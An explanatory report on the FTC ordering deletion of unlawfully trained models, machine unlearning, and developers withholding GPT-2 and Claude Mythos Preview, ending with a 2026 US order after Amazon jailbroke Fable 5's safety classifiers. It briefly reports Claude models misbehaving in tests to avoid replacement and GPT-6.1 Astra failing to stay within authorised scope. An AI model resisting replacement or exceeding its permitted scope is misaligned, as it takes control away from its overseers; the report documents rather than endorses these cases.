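Italy's data-protection authority suspended ChatGPT but left OpenAI's models intact, even though it believed the company had trained them unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further, ordering companies in several cases since 2019 to destroy models they built from improperly obtained data. One example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a Californian company that ran the photo-storage app Ever.

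### Everalbum and its users' photographs

About 12 million people had installed Ever, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature that grouped each user's photos by the faces in them. The company turned face recognition on for every user of the mobile app and offered no way to turn it off. From May 2018 it asked users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union whether they wanted the feature, and in April 2019 it asked everyone else. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered said no.

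The FTC alleged that Everalbum deceived users about face recognition and photo deletion. From July 2018, a help page implied that Ever used face recognition only if the user had turned it on, which was untrue for most users until April 2019. Everalbum also told users that deactivating their accounts would delete their photos, but it kept all of those photos until at least October 2019. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017.

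Meanwhile, Everalbum was developing its own face-recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with faces from public collections to compile four training datasets. It discarded the technology it had developed with the first two and submitted the technology from the third to the federal standards institute for accuracy testing. It used the fourth to develop the version that ran in Ever and that it sold to businesses, under the name Paravision, for uses such as security and access control.

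The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company behind the Ever photo app 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the "face embeddings" (strings of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly consented to them. It also had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. For each step, it had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep anything that a law, court or government agency required, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit, but it had to say what it was keeping and destroy it within 30 days of the requirement ending. The FTC voted 5–0 to accept the settlement in January 2021 and made it final in May.

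### Why the FTC went beyond the data

If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept what its software had learned from them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes a model's functions as a legacy of its training data, so fully removing the data means deleting the model too. The commissioners also made a moral argument. *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) welcomes the order because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". It notes that earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, comparing the remedy to making a deceptive seller hand back its takings.

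The facts in the complaint, though, show only a weak connection between the deception and the models. Everalbum compiled the first three datasets before the misleading help page appeared. For the fourth it used only photos from users who had turned face recognition on, and it left deactivated accounts out of all four. Neither of the two charges concerned the training itself. The FTC could reasonably reply that people who let an app sort their albums had not agreed to help build a product for security firms, and that the promise of deletion may have encouraged some of them to upload photos. But it did not charge the company with either. The order also made no exception for models trained only on the photos of people who had consented.

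The deletion probably hurt Everalbum less than it might have. The company had closed the Ever app in August 2020, and JD Supra reports that Paravision said its newest model used none of the app's data. The company could therefore keep selling face recognition.

### Cambridge Analytica, WW and Rite Aid

The FTC used this remedy against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, before the Everalbum settlement that the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described as apparently the first of its kind. Cambridge Analytica profiled American voters with data from a Facebook app. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, trained an algorithm to predict personality from the pages people had "liked". The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any work product derived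 from it, "including any algorithms or equations", within ten days of the order taking effect.

As Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission*, the Commission decided the case against Cambridge Analytica by default because the company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint. Mintz (2024) mistakenly calls the outcome a settlement. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, did settle, on terms that also required them to destroy algorithms.

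In 2022 the FTC used the remedy for the first time under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight and collected their data without proper parental consent. The companies agreed to destroy within 90 days any models built on the data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). They also paid a $1.5 million penalty, the Justice Department announced.

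The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid differed from the earlier ones because its main allegation was unfairness. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system had flagged innocent customers. The FTC said Rite Aid had not taken reasonable care to prevent such harm. The company agreed to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to delete them too.

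### A power no court has tested

The FTC's general authority comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and lets the Commission order a company to stop them. Phillips cites Supreme Court decisions that allow the Commission to write orders broad enough to prevent similar conduct in future. This authority more clearly covers an order to stop a deceptive practice than an order to destroy an existing model. The best argument for ordering deletion is probably that the company keeps benefiting from its deception for as long as it uses the model.

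No judge has had to decide whether that argument is right. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself. Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations and waived its right to judicial review. Both sides had agreed to the WW order before a federal court approved it. A developer facing the loss of a frontier model would have far more reason to contest an order, and the result is hard to predict.

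The FTC's weak financial powers made deletion more attractive. It could not fine Everalbum for a first violation of section 5 because, as Chopra complained, the Commission had never turned its past decisions on data deception into a formal rule. It could seek penalties, of up to $43,280 per violation, only if the company later broke the order. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* suggests that the timing was connected to a challenge to the FTC's power to recover money, which the Supreme Court was then considering. The Court ruled against the agency in that case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in April 2021.

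The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open.

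Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC still pursues companies that make false claims about what their AI can do. Everalbum's false claims were instead about its users' data, so it is unclear whether the FTC would demand the same remedy today.

### Destruction under copyright law

American copyright law gives courts a much older power to order destruction. Under section 503 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), a court may impound infringing copies during a case. In its final judgment, it may order those copies destroyed, along with the plates, moulds, film negatives and "other articles" that could be used to make more.

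A claimant could make two arguments that section 503 covers a model. The first is that the weights themselves are a copy of a work if the model has memorised it so thoroughly that it can reproduce it. The second is that the model is an article for making copies, like a printing plate. Two European courts disagreed on the first argument in November 2025. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that a model that does not store the images used to train it is not an infringing copy. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither court was applying section 503, but an American judge would face a similar question.

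The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. Eight other newspapers made the same request in April 2024. By the end of 2025, no American court had ordered the destruction of a generative AI model under section 503 of the Copyright Act. A claimant first has to prove infringement and overcome the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Even then the judge may refuse, because section 503 allows destruction but does not require it. In its $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but no models.

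### How to take data out of a model

Removing a record from a company's disks does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. In the simplest form of training, the program updates the weights after each example:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the model's error rises as each weight increases, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the step size. The program calculates each gradient from the current weights, which every earlier example has shifted. If the program used a photograph at step 500, subtracting that step's adjustment from the finished model would not remove the photograph's influence, because every later step would have been different without it.

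The sure way to remove the photograph's influence is to delete the model and train a new one without the photograph. This may be affordable for a small face-recognition model, but retraining a leading general-purpose model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. With 20 equal shards, each record influences only one of the 20 models. To remove a record, the developer retrains that model without it, which repeats 5% of the training. If the developer also saved copies of the model at intervals, it can restart from the last copy made before the model was trained on that record. On average, this saves almost half of the remaining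 work.

The advantage shrinks quickly when there are many records to remove. If 20 records are scattered at random, a given shard has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of containing none of them, so the developer has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. With 100 records, it has to retrain nearly all of them. Everalbum used millions of faces, so sharding would have helped only if the company had kept its users' photos and the public collections in separate shards.

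Developers also have to plan for sharding before training, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data. That may be acceptable for a simple classification task, but it is a serious handicap for a large language model, whose abilities depend on training one network on an enormous amount of text.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the unwanted data. One technique reverses the usual training step to make the model worse on the chosen examples, while further training on other material protects its remaining abilities. But a model can stop displaying knowledge that its weights still hold. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that language models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that this kind of unlearning was supposed to remove.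 The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run.

Approximate unlearning would not have satisfied the Everalbum order, which required the company to destroy the models themselves. Sharding, which means training separate models on separate parts of the data, might have let the company keep some models, since the order would not have covered one trained only on publicly available photos of faces.

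### Copies, descendants and proof

Deleting one file achieves little if other copies survive. The Everalbum order applied to the company, its successors and staff, and anyone knowingly acting with them. It did not clearly cover a customer who independently ran a copy of the software. Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC the name and contact details of everyone it had shared the data with, so investigators at least knew where to look.

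A developer may also have built newer models from the old one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. A fine-tuned model starts with weights shaped by the original data, so it falls fairly clearly within the phrase "developed in whole or in part". A model trained on another model's outputs is a harder case, because it may contain none of the old weights and may never have processed the original data. The Cambridge Analytica order probably includes such a model, because it covered any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. Everalbum's lawyers could more easily have argued that the Everalbum order excluded one, because it covered only models developed "using" the biometric information.

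The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements to verify deletion. It could also demand records from Everalbum with ten days' notice, interview the company's staff and pose as a customer. Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, and MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* says the FTC promised to make the report public.

Even an honest certificate of deletion covers only the data and models its signatory controls. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the Facebook data. Kogan and one of the affiliates certified that they had, but Phillips records that other people or companies still held the data, or models based on it.

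To look for remaining copies of a model, an inspector could take a digital fingerprint of its file, search the company's servers and backups for matches, and check the storage logs for transfers. These checks cannot rule out a copy on an undisclosed disk. Checking a claim of unlearning is harder. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with and without a particular record can lead to the same weights. An inspector therefore has to audit the training process, because the weights alone cannot establish that a developer has removed the record.

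### Whether deletion goes too far

Deletion makes most sense when the model is the main thing a company gained by breaking the law. A fine may be smaller than the model's value, so a company that expects to keep the model can treat it as a cost of doing business. The threat of deletion also gives developers a reason to check where their data came from before training, when it is easy to leave data out.

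But deletion can be far too harsh for the violation. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* objects that the agency never alleged any misuse of Everalbum's technology, and that losing a model can hurt a company more than a payment would. The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum, so read literally it would require deleting a frontier model because of one unlawfully collected record among billions. Everalbum's case, which involved millions of faces, was nowhere near that extreme. For a large general-purpose model, a court could reasonably ask how much the unlawful data contributed and whether a narrower remedy would remove the benefit the company gained from it.

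Deletion can also destroy evidence. A model's output may show what its developer trained it on, for instance by reproducing a passage from a book. The FTC's exceptions for legal obligations protect lawsuits already under way but do not help people who do not yet know they have a claim.

An authority also cannot give back a deleted model if its decision turns out to have been wrong. When the Rome court annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine, the company had lost no more than the cost of a guarantee and some legal fees. The FTC reversed its decision on Rytr. If either case had involved deletion, the reversal would have come too late to save the model. Where an appeal is possible, it would be safer to forbid the company to use the model and leave the weights with an independent custodian until the case ends. The Cambridge Analytica order already took part of this approach by separately banning the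 company from benefiting from the data or anything derived from it.

Some developers' policies now favour keeping old models. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses extensively in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It also cited tests in which some Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced.

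Anthropic can keep a model's weights in storage after withdrawing the model from customers, so its promise to preserve weights does not guarantee continued access. The promise is also voluntary, and a lawful deletion order would override it, although one draft bill in Congress would bar the government from destroying a model. While the company stores the weights, it has to guard every retired model against theft as carefully as a current one.

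## Developers that withheld a model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

No law required OpenAI to withhold its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, or Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies said that their model was good enough for people to misuse and that others needed time to prepare, which is the argument that society is not ready. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months. Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, but nine weeks later it offered the public a newer model with added safeguards.

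### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, although a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive or fake social media posts.

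There were four versions of GPT-2, which differed in their number of parameters (essentially, weights). OpenAI published them one at a time:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
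| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

In February OpenAI said only that it was not releasing the full model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company revised its position in May, when it began to speak of a staged release. In November OpenAI described this as its "original staged release plan", but it had started withholding the model before deciding how it would release it.

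### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples.

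The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 10 of 1,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of article, it will flag 9 or 10 of the machine-written ones, along with about 50 written by people. OpenAI concluded that detection would also need human judgment and information about where a text came from.

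The company also looked for actual misuse. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The researchers found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but hardly any explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The talk had declined by mid-May. However, the researchers could not observe state-backed groups and other highly skilled attackers, whom they considered the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model.

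### What nine months achieved

The delay produced research, a detector and a legal template that other developers could reuse. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages. The last three months of the delay probably did little to prevent disinformation, since anyone could already download a version of GPT-2 that people found almost as convincing.

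Other developers were also catching up. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student, decided not to publish his replica after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published theirs partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results without OpenAI's help.

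The apparent rarity of misuse does not show whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented any harm. Misuse may have been rare because people had time to prepare or because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, and some misuse may have gone unseen.

According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought the delay was a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's motives are impossible to establish. But a company that announces a model is too dangerous to publish also tells potential attackers that it is worth having. Solaiman and colleagues believed that the media attention had led the forum users to start discussing misuse.

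*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but also describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

GPT-2's dangers were mostly predictions, but by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had already used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples, all since fixed by the software's maintainers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without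 detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to let an attacker with an ordinary user account take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic worried most about the third kind of skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attack components and combine these into a complete attack. The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and it wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible first.

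Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, did not require this decision. Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. To its credit, the company went beyond its rules, but this meant that outsiders had no threshold published in advance to check the decision against.

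### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

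On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. About 200 organisations had access at that point. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

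### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the model's results on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a single weakness. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025.

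In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement was probably real, because the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six on the first simulation could easily be chance.

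AISI concluded from these tests only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, which many organisations have. The tests do not establish that the model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain.

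The May results also show that Anthropic's lead on one test, "The Last Ones", was short, which affects how much time it could gain by withholding Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result about a month after AISI had published it.

### What defenders did with the time

The partners found flaws much faster than before. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times the usual number of patches.

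Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

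The backlog had not cleared by November. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November the ledger showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in early September. Garrity called this a "staggering failure".

His comparison is harsher than the evidence warrants. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* counts 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but maintainers had not yet fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew of, compared with 0.6% of everything on the ledger. The ledger also appears to leave out flaws that partners such as Mozilla repaired in their own software. Garrity traced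 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the company may be undercounting fixes.

Even 4% is very low, though, and some of the reports were poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 reports by early November, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low severity. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The delay gave well-staffed companies a head start, but open-source maintainers had too few people to get through the long list of work they received.

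Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. As with GPT-2, the lack of visible harm could mean either that the precaution worked or that it was unnecessary.

The accusation of seeking publicity also returned. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. AISI's results are some evidence against his claim about Mythos's ability, since Mythos Preview clearly outperformed the earlier models in its simulation, but they measured attacks on artificial networks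 more than the discovery of flaws in real software. His objection about the missing details is stronger because, although Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, nobody can check most of its claims while they stay secret, until the flaws are fixed.

### How Fable 5 reached the public

Anthropic said on 22 May that it had not released a model of Claude Mythos Preview's class because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop such safeguards, and a week later it released Claude Fable 5.

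Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models explains that the company trained a new model, rather than adding a filter to Mythos Preview, and offered it in two configurations with the same weights. Trusted partners received Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, while the public received Fable 5, which has classifiers, programs that monitor for requests about cybersecurity, biology and certain other subjects. When a classifier detects such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's testing suggested that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

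This design largely explains why Anthropic appeared to reverse its position within a week. On 2 June it was describing safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model's cyber skills for good purposes but not for bad ones. With Fable 5 it blocked most of those skills and released everything else. That was a narrower restriction than withholding the whole model from programmers, scientists and office workers because of its abilities in one field. Anthropic might have been able to give them access earlier if it had built the classifiers sooner.

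In April Anthropic had stressed the need to repair the world's software, but when it released Fable 5, maintainers had repaired few of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The release depended on the classifiers instead. A developer can build classifiers more easily than it can get the world's software repaired, but the public's safety then depends on nobody getting past them. Later in June, the US government ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to take both configurations offline.

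Anthropic continued to limit access to the model's cyber capabilities. In August it made Mythos 5 available through its security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

### OpenAI's two decisions in September 2026

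OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way to Fable 5. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full capabilities.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not dependably do what its developers intended. Better defences at hospitals or banks would not fix this, but OpenAI can try to correct it by training the model further. The company's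 condition for release, that the model passes the tests, is fairly clear, though outsiders still have to trust its account of those tests.

### Who checked the companies' judgement

OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, negotiated the terms of their access and decided when their findings justified release. The most effective check on OpenAI came from students, who could afford to copy GPT-2, reach their own view and publish their own version. OpenAI had not planned this check, and very few organisations could afford to do the same with a frontier model in 2026.

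AISI provided a better check on Mythos Preview, because it tested the model itself and published results that Anthropic did not control. It confirmed that the model was unusually capable of attacks, but did not decide whether Anthropic should withhold it, for how long, or who should have it in the meantime. The launch partners were less independent, because they received free usage, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

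*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work like Project Glasswing, but it kept selecting the participants.

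Anthropic's choice of who gets early access matters commercially as well as for safety, because an organisation with access can repair its products before its competitors know what is wrong with theirs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. A software maker that was left out had no independent body to appeal to and no published list to show whether its rivals had access.

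## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: how it was decided

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use them. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The US government had never taken such sweeping steps to restrict foreign access to an American company's frontier models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

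The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of how serious the bypass was and of what happened in the hours before the order. Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but the public version, Fable 5, had classifiers that passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These requests concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), according to Hawley in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. Users saw a message when the weaker model was replying, as *Behold Mythos!* notes. Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal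 with misuse.

The classifiers were therefore the main barrier between the public and the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request and would have given anyone who learned it something close to Mythos 5. A narrow jailbreak produces only a particular kind of answer that the classifiers should have stopped.

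It also matters how dangerous that answer is. In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic explained that its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. They also apply a "safety margin", blocking many harmless requests that do not look clearly safe. A jailbreak may therefore give an attacker real help, or it may only produce a harmless answer that the classifiers normally block as a precaution.

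According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that somebody would probably find one eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find, and to catch, through monitoring, anyone who used them. One narrow jailbreak was therefore consistent with what Anthropic expected, though officials who expected the safeguards to work every time would see it as a failure.

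### What officials knew before the launch

The government knew about Fable 5 before its release. Officials had been given access to Mythos several weeks earlier, and federal agencies were experimenting with it, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Several officials had raised concerns that people could use Mythos to attack critical infrastructure such as the financial system. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government several times about the release planned for 9 June and the government did not object. President Trump had also recently signed an executive order that let agencies inspect frontier models before release if the developer agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times, the executive order expressly stated that it did not create a mandatory licensing regime.

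Officials were more worried about who was using Mythos. The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defenders. The administration approved the list. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more organisations already had access, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* recounts. Anthropic took several days to name them, and the administration began reviewing export controls in the meantime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

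One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. It also cites a source close to Anthropic, who said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked, and the Post's claim that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

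If these reports are right, officials were considering the measure before they heard about Amazon's finding, which would help explain how they produced an order in about a day. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and the Post's story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. But Wired's sources also placed the dispute over SK Telecom before that warning.

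### Amazon's warning on 11 June

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its release. They used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a conversation about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

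Herrera and Nolan attribute this version to unnamed people familiar with Amazon, who also said Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from Anthropic's competitors. If so, the administration acted on only part of his warning.

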